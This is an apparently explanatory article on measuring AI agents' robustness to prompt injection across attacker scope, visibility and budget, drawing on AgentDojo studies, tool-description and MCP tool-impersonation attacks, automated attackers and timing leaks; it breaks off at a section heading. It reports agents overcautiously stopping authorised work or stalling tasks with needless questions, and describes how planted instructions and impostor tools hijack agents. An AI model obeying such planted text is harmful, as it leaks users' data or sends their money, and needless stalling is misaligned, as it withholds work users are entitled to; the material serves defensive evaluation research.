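# Comparing the robustness of AI agents across threat models: attacker scope, visibility and budget

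## What a threat model for an AI agent specifies

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading what they return. Companies use agents to sort mail, write software, search the web and make payments. Much of the text an agent reads comes from people other than its user, and some of those people may plant instructions in it. An agent is robust to the extent that it keeps doing its user's work, and nothing else, despite such instructions. The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

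An ASR depends on the attacker as well as the agent. A stranger who can send one email is a weaker opponent than a supplier who writes the descriptions of the agent's tools, and an agent that resists the stranger may not resist the supplier. Changing the attack can even change how agents rank. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35 of 78 pairs of models swapped order when the same planted text was moved from a tool's output to the tool's description. An ASR therefore means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is.

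### The agent loop

One invented example is an office assistant with tools for mail, calendar, web browsing and payments. Its user, an office manager, asks it every morning to add any deadlines in the new mail to the calendar. Real products are similar. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes assistants that check a calendar, summarise a chat thread and file a ticket while answering one request, and notes that outsiders can write into every source such an assistant reads.

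The office assistant's input starts with a system prompt, in which the developer has written standing instructions ("you work for this firm; keep its records confidential"). The tool descriptions follow, giving each tool's name, what it does and the arguments it takes. The manager's request comes next. The model responds with a tool call to list unread messages. The software around the model, often called the harness, executes the call and appends the tool output, here the text of the messages, to everything that came before. The model then receives the whole record again and produces either another tool call or a final answer. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

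The weak point is how the harness passes the conversation to the model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that the harness turns it into one continuous sequence of tokens, in which only special markers separate the developer's rules, the user's request and the body of an email. Nothing in the model's architecture keeps them apart. Developers train models to give system prompts more authority than tool outputs, but this learned behaviour can fail.

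A developer also cannot simply train the model to ignore every instruction in a tool output. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that asks for the confirmation code it has just sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores this request cannot finish the task. The agent therefore has to distinguish legitimate instructions from planted ones, even though both arrive through the same channel.

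### Malicious users and third parties

Two different people may want the office assistant to misbehave, and the first is its user. An employee might type a request meant to override the developer's rules and obtain the salary file. This is direct prompt injection, which *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) treats as a conflict between the user and the developer or system instructions. In a jailbreak, which is closely related, a user tries to get content that the model was trained to refuse.

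The other is a third party who takes no part in the conversation. For example, a supposed supplier emails an invoice containing a sentence addressed to any AI system that may process it. The manager's request is innocent, but the assistant encounters the attacker's instruction when it opens the email. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make an agent act against its user by planting an instruction in material the agent reads. In work on agents, "prompt injection" without an adjective generally means this kind.

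Refusing the request may be the right response to a malicious user, but if a third party planted the instruction, the assistant should skip the planted sentence and finish the calendar. Refusing would penalize the manager for receiving a bad email. The two attackers also have different means. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), the direct attacker supplies a bounded series of user messages, whereas the indirect attacker is a content publisher who may edit only one designated piece of outside content. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) adds two slower attacks in which the user is also innocent: the attacker contaminates the agent's stored memory, which affects a later task, or supplies a poisoned "skill", a ready-made component that the agent loads when needed.

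### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model for an agent has five parts.

- The goal is the outcome the attacker wants, in a form that a tester can check, such as a payment of 2,000 euros to a given account.
- The scope is the set of places in the agent's input that the attacker can write to: a web page, a tool output, a tool description.
- The visibility is what the attacker knows beforehand and what feedback comes back after each attempt.
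- The budget is what the attacker may spend, always with a unit: attempts, turns, computation, money or time.
- The system under test is everything on the other side. For the office assistant that means the model version, the system prompt, the tools, any filters, and whether the payment tool asks a human to confirm.

In earlier work on machine learning security, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) listed the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Visibility corresponds to knowledge, and capabilities cover both scope and budget. For agents, it is useful to separate scope from budget, because there is no common scale for comparing an attacker who has a thousand attempts at a web page with one who has a single attempt at a tool description.

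Carlini and colleagues also argued for stating a threat model because, without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker who can rewrite the system prompt can easily refute "Our assistant resists prompt injection", but its maker will reply that the claim wasn't about that attacker. An experiment could disprove a more specific claim, such as "Our assistant resists instructions in the body of an email from a sender who has one attempt". If somebody then breaks the assistant through a tool description, a buyer will want to know, but the attack doesn't refute the specific claim.

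Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI specify all five parts in their test of an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which they trained against the company's own models. GPT-Red's goals include extracting simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory. Its scope is a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, and it may not alter files that carry the user's standing instructions. It typically sees the latest user message and the original text it will alter, and its budget is a limited number of queries to the target. After a query, it sometimes also sees the target's full run and the probabilities the model assigned to its words. A stranger who emails the office assistant gets no such information, so a success by GPT-Red does not show that the stranger would succeed.

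The weakest plausible attacker on the office assistant is a stranger who can send one email, knows only that the firm uses some AI assistant, and never sees what it does. Three other attackers have the same goal and target the same system, but each differs from the stranger on one axis. Comparing them with the stranger shows what each axis does.

| Attacker | Scope | Visibility | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
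| Stranger (starting point) | Body of an email | Knows that an assistant exists; no feedback | 1 attempt |
| Add-on publisher | Description of a calendar tool | As the stranger | 1 attempt |
| Former contractor | Body of an email | Knows the system prompt and all tool descriptions; no feedback | 1 attempt |
| Persistent stranger | Body of an email | As the stranger | 100 attempts |

If the assistant resists the stranger but pays the add-on publisher, the difference is due to scope, because nothing else has changed. In practice, someone who publishes a calendar add-on probably also knows a good deal about the assistants that load it, and so differs from the stranger in both scope and visibility. Each combination of scope, visibility and budget is a cell in a grid, and a sweep is a series of tests that fills in the cells.

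### AgentDojo as a test bed

Filling in a cell requires an environment where an agent can do harm without real consequences. Much of the later work runs on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four domains: an office workspace with mail, calendar and cloud storage; the chat service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each domain has a set of records (its state), such as messages, appointments or transactions, and tools that read or change them.

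Each domain also has a list of user tasks, which are legitimate requests such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and a list of injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as sending a security code to an outside address. AgentDojo makes one scenario from each pairing of a user task with an injection task in the same domain. In the first version, the workspace domain had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which gave 240 scenarios. Slack had 21 and 5 (105 scenarios), travel 20 and 7 (140), and banking 16 and 9 (144), for a total of 629 scenarios from 97 user tasks.

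To test one scenario, AgentDojo loads the domain's records, some of which contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. It fills these with the attacker's text and gives the agent the user task. When the agent has finished, one function checks whether it fulfilled the user's request, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Both functions are ordinary code that inspects the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a second language model as judge because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge as well.

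Two features of AgentDojo's design affect how to read its scores. First, it stores a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, which helps testers put the planted text where the agent will look. The ASR therefore approximates the chance that an attack succeeds once the agent has read it, and does not reflect how hard it is to get the text in front of the agent. Second, an attack counts as successful only if the agent completes every part of the injected task. One travel injection task required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. It succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-4o, although the model often did one of the two. An attack that leaked the user's details without booking the hotel would count as a failure.

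AgentDojo supplies the attacker's goals, the environment and the places where the attacker can write, while the tester decides how much the attacker knows and how many attempts it gets. A US government version, *agentdojo inspect*, added tasks on mass data theft that are now in the main release, and Hofer and colleagues counted more than 900 pairs of user task and attacker goal in 2026. Two papers that both report an attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo may therefore have calculated it over different numbers of pairs.

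### Attack success and utility

With a check for each side, the measures follow directly. Over a set of runs with an attack under way,

ASR = (runs in which the attacker's goal came about) ÷ (all attacked runs).

Utility is the share of legitimate user tasks that the agent completes. Testers measure it once without an attack (benign utility) and once during an attack (utility under attack). Some researchers, including Wallace and colleagues, use attack success rate (ASR) to mean the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeds. That measure is better written as ASR@k, where k is the number of attempts.

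An agent that does nothing achieves an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, the best possible score. Suppose one version of the office assistant answers every request with an apology and never calls a tool. Across 100 scenarios, it sends no money or mail, so the attacker never succeeds, but it also completes none of the manager's tasks. A second version completes 90 of the 100 tasks and pays the attacker in 5 scenarios. Ranking by ASR alone would place the first version above the second, even though the first is useless to the manager.

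Milder cases occur in practice. Dhouib and colleagues found that training a model to resist injections can make it stop partway through legitimate work. In one of their examples, the model without this training fetched a verification code with its tools and completed a password change that the user had authorised. The trained model stopped and asked the user for the code, despite an instruction to complete the task on its own. They then compared defences on AgentDojo using the open model Gemma. Their own method cut the ASR from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered benign utility by one percentage point. An earlier method, SecAlign++, was about as robust but lowered benign utility by seven points, a difference that a table of ASRs would not show.

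Utility under attack also captures cases where the attacker's goal fails but the planted text still keeps the agent from completing the user's task. Definitions vary slightly. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run as a success for the user only if it has no adversarial side effects, while Dhouib and colleagues consider only whether the run passes the check for the user's task. An assistant that fills in the calendar and also pays the attacker fails under the first definition but passes under the second.

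An agent can also have a low ASR because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injection. Those scores are now out of date, but any small model can still score low for this reason. AgentDojo lets a tester check for this by giving the agent the injection task openly, as a user request, and seeing whether the agent can complete it.

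An evaluation can credit the attacker with outcomes that would have happened anyway. If the attacker's goal is for the agent to recommend a certain hotel, the agent will recommend it in some runs without an attack. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) corrects for this by rerunning each attacked case with harmless content in place of the attack and subtracting the second success rate from the first. The correction is close to zero when the goal is a payment to a stranger's account, which is one reason to prefer such goals.

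### Where the sweep comes from

Researchers were testing a single system against increasingly strong attackers before language-model agents existed. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) applied this method to spam filters. The filters gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in a message, and called it spam if the total was high enough. The simulated spammer knew all the weights and could insert or disguise up to *n* words per message, so its best strategy was to change the words with the largest weights first until it reached that limit.

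They built eight filters from two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes, and plotted a measure of accuracy against *n*. At *n* = 0, without an attack, the eight performed almost identically. As *n* grew, their accuracy diverged, and a logistic regression with a vocabulary of 20,000 words clearly performed best. By 30 to 50 changed words, the accuracy of all eight had collapsed. In a second experiment, on detecting network intrusions, the setting that was slightly better without an attack became the worse one as soon as the attacker controlled about 1% of the training data.

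*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; work from 2013) varied both what the attacker knew and how much the attacker could change. It tested detectors of malicious PDF files against attackers with perfect or limited knowledge of the detector, and in each case gradually increased the number of changes allowed to the file. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, called the plot of performance against attack strength a security evaluation curve, and recommended it as a fairer way to compare defences than accuracy at a single point.

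By 2019 the curve had become a standard recommendation for image classifiers, where attack strength meant how far the attacker could alter the pixels. Carlini and colleagues advised researchers to plot attack success against this "perturbation budget" and to report accuracy without an attack, much as agent researchers now report utility. They also used the curve to find bugs in attacks. Success should never fall as the budget grows, and it should reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, since the attacker can then replace the whole image.

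Only part of this carries over to agents. Unlike a pixel change, an instruction in an email has no natural measure of size, so "budget" has come to mean attempts, computation or money. Scope and visibility have no numerical scale, so a sweep of agents yields a grid of scope and visibility settings, with a curve of success against budget in each cell. The 100% check does not carry over either. A persistent stranger with unlimited attempts can still only write emails, and if the assistant's payment tool always requires the manager's confirmation, success may level off far below 100% even in a sound test.

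## What the attacker can write to

No matter how many emails the persistent stranger sends, the text reaches the office assistant only in the body of messages that the mail tool returns. To define an attacker's scope exactly, a tester lists every piece of text that enters the model's input during a run and marks the pieces the attacker can create or change. For the office assistant, the list includes individual fields, such as an email's sender, subject and body.

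Published threat models are usually coarser. *SEAL* (2026), a paper on poisoned tools, lists four entry points: the user's query, environmental content, retrieved memories and tool descriptions. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes that neither a malicious user nor a third party can change the model, the system prompt or the tools' code. Results obtained under those assumptions therefore do not cover a supplier who can swap one tool for another.

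### Ordering scopes by inclusion

One scope is wider than another if it contains every place in the other and at least one more.

| Scope | Example | Wider than |
|---|---|---|
| One field of one tool output | Body of an email | – |
| All outputs of one tool | Everything the mail tool returns | The email body |
| Outputs of several tools | Everything the mail and calendar tools return | Both of the above |
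| Description of one tool | Description of the calendar tool | None of the above |
| Description and outputs of one tool | Everything the publisher of the calendar tool controls | The calendar tool's description alone, or its outputs alone |
| The user's message | An employee's request | None of the above |

When one scope contains another, the two can be compared without an experiment. Let V(S) be the success rate of the best attack available to an attacker with scope S, with the goal, visibility, budget and agent held fixed. If T contains S, then V(S) ≤ V(T), because the attacker with scope T can use the attack designed for S and ignore the extra places. This gives testers a check like the one Carlini and colleagues recommended for budgets. If measured success falls when the scope widens, it means that the attack used the extra places poorly, not that the agent is safer against the stronger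 attacker.

Many pairs have no such order. For example, neither an email body nor a tool description contains the other. An employee who types requests to the assistant may have no way to write into incoming mail, and *AgentVisor* defines direct injection as using no outside content. The testing framework DoomArena likewise separates malicious users from malicious environments. The inequality does not apply to these pairs, so only measurement can show which place is more dangerous. If the answer were the same for every agent, testers could try the more dangerous place and skip the other.

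### The same text in a tool output and a tool description

Sakib and colleagues tested this for tool outputs and tool descriptions. They ran 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo's four domains and gave each agent an attacker-controlled tool. They appended the planted text to the tool's output in one condition and the same text, byte for byte, to its description in the other. They kept the user task, the attacker's goal, the other tools, the harness and the success check the same, so every run had a matched control. The two conditions totaled 6,830 attack attempts.

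Averaged over all models, the ASR was 37.5% for outputs and 31.5% for descriptions. Individual models had much larger gaps between the two, some with a higher ASR for outputs and others for descriptions.

| Model | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Testing only with text planted in tool outputs would have given GPT-5.4 a perfect score and ranked Gemini-3-Flash far above GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 scores far above both other models when the attacker plants text in tool descriptions.

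Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) swapped order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on half the pairs on average, which is within the study's 95% confidence interval of 39.7% to 52.6%. Knowing which of two models did better against planted outputs therefore helps very little in predicting which will do better against planted descriptions. The share of reversed pairs ranged from 38.5% in the travel domain to 57.7% in the workspace domain.

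By the study's figures for each model and domain, 16 of the 35 reversals involve Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5.4. Among the other 11 models, 19 of 55 pairs (35%) reverse. That is fewer than the half expected by chance, but still too many for the order to be a good basis for choosing between two models.

Sakib and colleagues also measured how much risk an output-only test misses by subtracting the success rate for outputs from the higher of the two success rates. The mean shortfall was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4. Gemini-3-Flash had a shortfall of 65.8 points and GPT-5.4 one of 29.4; without them, the mean drops to 2.1. Testing outputs alone therefore misses little for a typical model. However, these two were the only models with success rates below 10% on tool outputs, so a buyer who used that test to choose the safest model would have picked one whose risk it greatly understated.

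Sakib and colleagues tested whether a tester could predict a model's weaker place instead of trying both. They held out one domain at a time, used the other three to find each model's weaker place, and attacked only that place in the held-out domain. The choice was right in 76.9% of the 52 cases. Attack success reached 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for testing tool outputs alone and 46.5% for a tester who already knew the weaker place. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the confidence interval for the gain runs from −1.5 to 18.2 points and includes zero. Always picking tool outputs would also have been right, or tied, in 34 of the 52 cases, only about six fewer than the rule. A rule drawn from other providers' models reached 30.5%, which was worse than testing outputs alone. The most practical option was to try five scenarios in both places and continue with the weaker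 one, which reached 44.1%.

Two limits of the experiment affect what "the same attack" means. All the main results come from a single template, which presents the attacker's task as something the agent must do before the tool will work properly. That claim fits a tool's description better than its output, which arrives after the tool has run, so an attacker who tailored the text to each place might get different results in both. Moving the text also changes when the model reads it, because a description is in the model's input from the start, while an output appears only if the agent calls the tool.

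A small replication outside AgentDojo, with four models and 160 runs, supports the main finding but also shows that a model's weaker place can change with the setting. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash again succeeded only through descriptions (100%, against 0% through outputs), and GPT-4.1 was again more vulnerable to outputs. Llama-3.3-70B was more vulnerable to planted outputs in all four AgentDojo domains, but in the replication its ASR was 25% for outputs and 75% for descriptions. A tester should therefore measure both places again when the setting changes.

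### Defences that cover only one place

A defence can miss the same attacks that a test misses. Sakib and colleagues ran three of AgentDojo's defences with three models in the banking domain. One repeats the user's request to the model. Another, spotlighting, puts markers around tool outputs so that the model can distinguish them from instructions. The third, the tool filter, withholds the specifications of some tools from the model.

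| Defence | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeated request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request cut the success of planted outputs by almost half but did nothing against planted descriptions. A developer who tested only outputs would have concluded that it improved both security and utility. The filter stopped both attacks because the model never saw the hostile tool, but it also removed tools that the agent needed, and utility fell by more than half. The exact figures come from only three models and one domain and may not hold elsewhere, but the pattern follows from how the defences work. The first two defences act mainly on text that arrives during the run, whereas a tool description is present before the run begins.

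### Coding and graphical interfaces in the Opus 4.6 system card

Most published comparisons of attack surfaces lack such controls. A well-known example is in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In coding environments, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker had 200 attempts at each goal. In computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, the attacker succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts and reached 78.6% of goals within 200 attempts. Both results are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting, and without additional safeguards. With safeguards, the computer-use figures were 9.7% and 57.1%.

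Both tests used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. The previous computer-use test had become too easy, with Claude Opus 4.5 already reaching 0% on it with extended thinking, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to obtain a stronger version of the attacker for computer use. The card mentions no such change for coding. It therefore does not support the description by VentureBeat, a technology news site, of the comparison as moving "that same attack" from one system to the other. The card also reports how Opus 4.6 did against the original attacker, which makes a three-way comparison possible.

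| Environment | Attacker | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Graphical interface | Shade, original version | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface | Shade, stronger version | 17.8% | 78.6% |

The gap between coding and the graphical interface disappears with the original attacker. Changing the attacker within the graphical interface makes as large a difference as the one attributed to the interface in the headlines.

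The tasks also differed. The computer-use test seems to have used 14 attacker goals and the coding test 40, because every computer-use figure for 200 attempts is a multiple of 1/14 and every coding figure is a multiple of 1/40. Anthropic adds that the computer-use test uses a simplified scenario in which the model will always find the injection, and that success rates in real use would probably be lower.

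The gap could therefore come from the attacker, the tasks, the interface or some mixture. The card's figures can't separate these, though they point more towards the attacker than the interface. The best evidence that the interface matters is that, without extended thinking, the original attacker reached 7.14% of computer-use goals within 200 attempts, compared with 0% in coding. However, 7.14% would be only one success if there were 14 goals.

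Two tests labeled "browser use" may involve quite different attackers, because the label names only a kind of product. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported that at least one attack succeeded in 2.06% of 389 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each and extended thinking on. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of a later Anthropic card, lists the same model at 80.41% in browser use, in a test that apparently had 148 cases.

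Newer models have much lower scores. The same summary reports a single-attempt rate of 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview in computer use, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an ASR of 0% for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. These results, too, hold only for the attackers that Anthropic used.

### Position in the chain of tool calls

Two attackers who can each write to one tool output may differ in how early the agent reads that output. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) used 20 scenarios whose expected solution was a chain of three tool calls. Rashidi placed the injection in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth call. Against GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rates were 60%, 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%, respectively.

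Most of this decline occurred because GPT-4o-mini often finished the job early and never called the tool that held the planted text, not because it resisted the injection. Rashidi recorded these cases separately, so one can calculate the success rate among runs in which the agent read the injection.

| Position of the injection | Runs that reached it (of 20) | Successes | ASR, all runs | ASR, runs that reached it |
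|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st call | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2nd call | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3rd call | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4th call | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5th call | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The values in the last column still fall, but they come from a handful of runs. No task needed a fourth or fifth call, so an agent could reach those positions only by making extra calls. Longer tasks might give a different result.

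Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0% at every position. With the injection in the first output, it answered without calling any tool in 9 of the 20 runs, so those runs did not test its resistance. It ignored the injection in the other 11.

Two other studies also found that early injections work better. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that planting the text at the earliest point the attacker could reach gave a consistently higher ASR than using the second-earliest point or a random one. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested misleading instructions placed in a tool's description at different moments of a task. The ASR was 82% when the instructions were added before any sensitive data had entered the conversation, 62% when they were added afterwards, and 28% when they were added just before the final step.

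A tester needs to report both how often the agent encountered the injection and how often the attack succeeded. Anthropic's browser test counts only injections that the model viewed. The resulting success rate is the right figure for comparing how well models resist injections, but the rate over all runs is closer to the risk for someone whose agent may never open the poisoned page.

### Hostile tools

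An attacker who publishes a tool controls several fields at once and may publish more than one tool. Lee and colleagues studied WebMCP, a protocol through which websites offer tools directly to agents. Their attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component, and can change the page's list of tools. When the script registered a hostile tool under a legitimate tool's name before the real one loaded, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash called the hostile tool and sent it data in every run. This attack needs no persuasive text, because the genuine tool never reaches the model.

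They then kept the tool's name and the task fixed and varied one field at a time. A misleading description alone averaged an ASR of 93% over the three models. A flag marking the tool as read-only, and so apparently harmless, reached 87% by itself. Misleading text in the argument list worked every time on Gemini and never on the other two. These rates depend heavily on the rest of the set-up. With another tool name and four different tasks, the read-only flag alone averaged 6%.

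The inequality V(S) ≤ V(T) applies only to the best attack. Against Claude, the misleading description succeeded in 100% of runs, but adding a misleading argument list reduced that to 0%. An attacker who controls both fields could leave the argument list unchanged, so Claude is no safer against that attacker than against one who controls only the description.

An attacker can also add tools. Many agents load tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets one agent use tools from several providers. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) connected an agent to one legitimate server with a tool for fetching datasets, and to one hostile server offering imitations of it. The attack succeeds when the agent picks an imitation, a failure they call provider misbinding. The imitation doesn't need to contain any instructions.

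An attacker who controlled one tool could usually succeed by closely imitating another. Copying the name and description never worked on any of the five models if the hostile tool took unrelated arguments. When it also accepted the right arguments, the attack succeeded about 78% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose the imitation every time.

Anbiaee and colleagues let the hostile server advertise 1, 3, 5 or 10 tools. This number is better treated as the attacker's scope than as its budget, the term they use, because each extra tool is another place to write. The number made no difference where one tool already succeeded every time. It mattered for poorer imitations, such as tools with a matching name and arguments but an unrelated description. They ran 50 trials per setting for these imitations.

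| Model | 1 tool | 3 tools | 5 tools | 10 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 40% | 86% | 88% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The attack success rate against DeepSeek V3 falls from 28% with one hostile tool to 0% with ten (last column). An attacker who can advertise up to ten tools can still choose to advertise just one, so a tester who wants the risk from up to ten tools should report at least 28%.

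Claude Sonnet 5 almost never picked the imitation in this condition, but instead of picking the real tool, it asked the user which one to use in 22% of trials with one hostile tool and 60% with ten. When the hostile tools had copied names and descriptions but unrelated arguments, the share rose from 22% to 100%. These questions don't directly benefit the attacker, but they stall tasks that the user expected the agent to finish alone.

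## What the attacker can see

The former contractor differs from the stranger only in knowing the office assistant's system prompt and tool descriptions, so if the contractor succeeds more often, the cause is visibility.

### Model access, prior knowledge and feedback

Visibility has three parts, and an attacker can have a lot of one and little of another.

- Model access is what the attacker can do with the model itself. An attacker who has the weights, the numbers that define a trained model, can calculate how each change to the planted text affects the output. Most attackers can only send queries and observe the result.
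- Prior knowledge is what the attacker knows about the deployment before starting, such as the tool list, the system prompt, the user's task and any defence.
- Feedback is what the attacker learns after each attempt. It may be nothing, a success bit (whether the goal came about), a score, the transcript of the agent's tool calls and replies, or the model's reasoning.

The feedback an attacker gets depends largely on their position. A stranger who tries to obtain a payment learns whether the money arrives, which is a success bit. Someone who subscribes to the same assistant and attacks their own copy can read a transcript. Normally only an insider sees the scores a filter assigns to each message.

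As with scope, extra visibility can't weaken the best available attack, although a particular attack may use it badly.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with very little information. The attacker has no access to the model's weights and doesn't know the user's request or which defence the agent runs. It knows only what the public literature says about the main types of defence. It plants one text that agents may read while serving many different requests, and learns how many of those agents carried out its goal. Ma and colleagues justify this feedback by reasoning that a thief can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that fail. A language model uses the scores of earlier texts to propose why some did better, then writes a new one. It does this six times per goal.

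An attacker can defeat some filters without knowing they are there. PIGuard, a classifier that screens tool outputs for injections, stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini. AutoDojo, which was given no information about PIGuard, reached an attack success rate of 28.0% against the same model and filter.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) also withholds the weights, the system prompt and the defences, but its attacker knows the user's current task and writes a separate text for each scenario. After each attempt, the attacker learns whether it succeeded and receives a transcript of the tool calls, tool outputs and visible replies, without any hidden reasoning. A language model uses the transcript to diagnose why the attempt failed, then writes the next text. It also receives the document in which the last text appeared, so that it can match the style.

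The table compares these systems with TAP and GCG, two attacks that Hofer and colleagues tested and that are explained below.

| Attack | Model access | Prior knowledge | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDojo | Queries | Types of defence in general use | Number of user requests for which the attack worked |
| AutoPI | Queries | The user's task | Success bit and transcript |
| TAP | Queries | Prompt templates and tool schemas; in one version, the user's task | Score from a judge model, the agent's reply and tool calls |
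| GCG | Weights | As for TAP | How likely the model is to give the desired answer |

These differences make it hard to compare the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoDojo and AutoPI against Qwen3.6-35B in three AgentDojo domains. AutoDojo succeeded in 62.2% of scenarios, and the better of two AutoPI strategies succeeded in 86.9%. AutoPI may have the better search method, but it also had access to the user's task and to transcripts, which AutoDojo's threat model rules out. The experiment can't separate the effect of the search method from the effect of this extra access.

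More feedback doesn't necessarily help an attacker much. Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo a defence's internal scores and flags, and found the extra information "not particularly helpful". Their result applies to one search method with a small budget, and a method designed around those scores might benefit more.

### When timing reveals a secret

Feedback can guide the attacker's next attempt, and it can also directly reveal the information the attacker wants. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves this for a simple agent, using a formal definition of security. The definition compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if the attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent.

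This example adapts one of Dongol's to the office assistant. The manager approves the reply "4,200 euros" to a supplier. A safeguard allows one message, and only if its text matches the approved reply exactly. The assistant's memory also holds a private figure, the most the firm is willing to pay. The supplier has planted an instruction to send that figure, and the model follows it just before the planned reply.

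If the private figure is 5,000, the safeguard blocks the injected message and the planned reply goes out on schedule. If the private figure is 4,200, the injected message matches the approved text and goes out. It uses up the approval, so the safeguard blocks the planned reply. Either way, the supplier receives a single message saying "4,200 euros".

The agent is secure against a supplier who sees only the message, which reveals nothing about the private figure. If the supplier also sees the timing, they can tell that the message came one step early and infer that the figure is 4,200. The agent is then insecure, even though the planted text and the safeguard haven't changed. Dongol also defines an attacker who can see which calls the safeguard refuses, for instance through an error message. A benchmark that checks only the messages sent would miss both kinds of leak.

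### Two meanings of tool visibility

"Tool visibility" can mean the tools the attacker knows about or the tools the agent can call. Knowledge of the tools is part of the attacker's visibility, while the list of callable tools is part of the system under test. A developer who removes the payment tool from the office assistant's list for the morning calendar task changes the assistant. The attacker may still know all about the payment tool but be unable to use it.

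*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) explains that no injection, however it is worded, can make an agent call a tool that is missing from its list when it reads the injection, so an attack that needs that tool fails. The paper therefore proposes recording whether the targeted tool was available at that moment, alongside whether the attack succeeded.

A small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) illustrates the effect. Rai built a simulated workplace with 42 tools and attacked an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B through tool results, with 108 runs in each of three set-ups.

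| How the agent gets its tools | ASR |
|---|---|
| It sees all tools and calls them directly | 14.8% |
| It searches for tools and writes a script that calls them | 9.3% |
| A smaller model first selects about 2.4 tools, and the agent writes a script | 0.0% |

Rai attributes the zero largely to the fact that the agent usually couldn't call the tools the attacker needed. The zero is therefore poor evidence that the model resists injections, and a developer who later adds a payment tool to the short list shouldn't expect the result to hold. The pilot also covered only six tasks, and only one style of attack succeeded in any set-up.

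Withholding tools may still be a good defence. In Rai's main evaluation, which had no attacks, the Qwen agent completed 98.3% of tasks with a preselected list of tools and 99.2% when it searched for tools itself. But the AgentDojo tool filter that Sakib and colleagues tested cut utility by more than half. The loss of utility depends on whether the selector keeps the tools that the task requires.

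An attacker can also target the selector. When Rai added one hostile tool whose description demanded selection in absolute terms, a language model acting as selector included it in all 39 tasks. It never included the tool under two milder descriptions. A selector that scored each tool separately still included the hostile tool in 62% of tasks under the absolute wording. A short tool list therefore gives less protection against an attacker who publishes tools than against one who can only send an email.

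### Weights, queries and knowledge of the task

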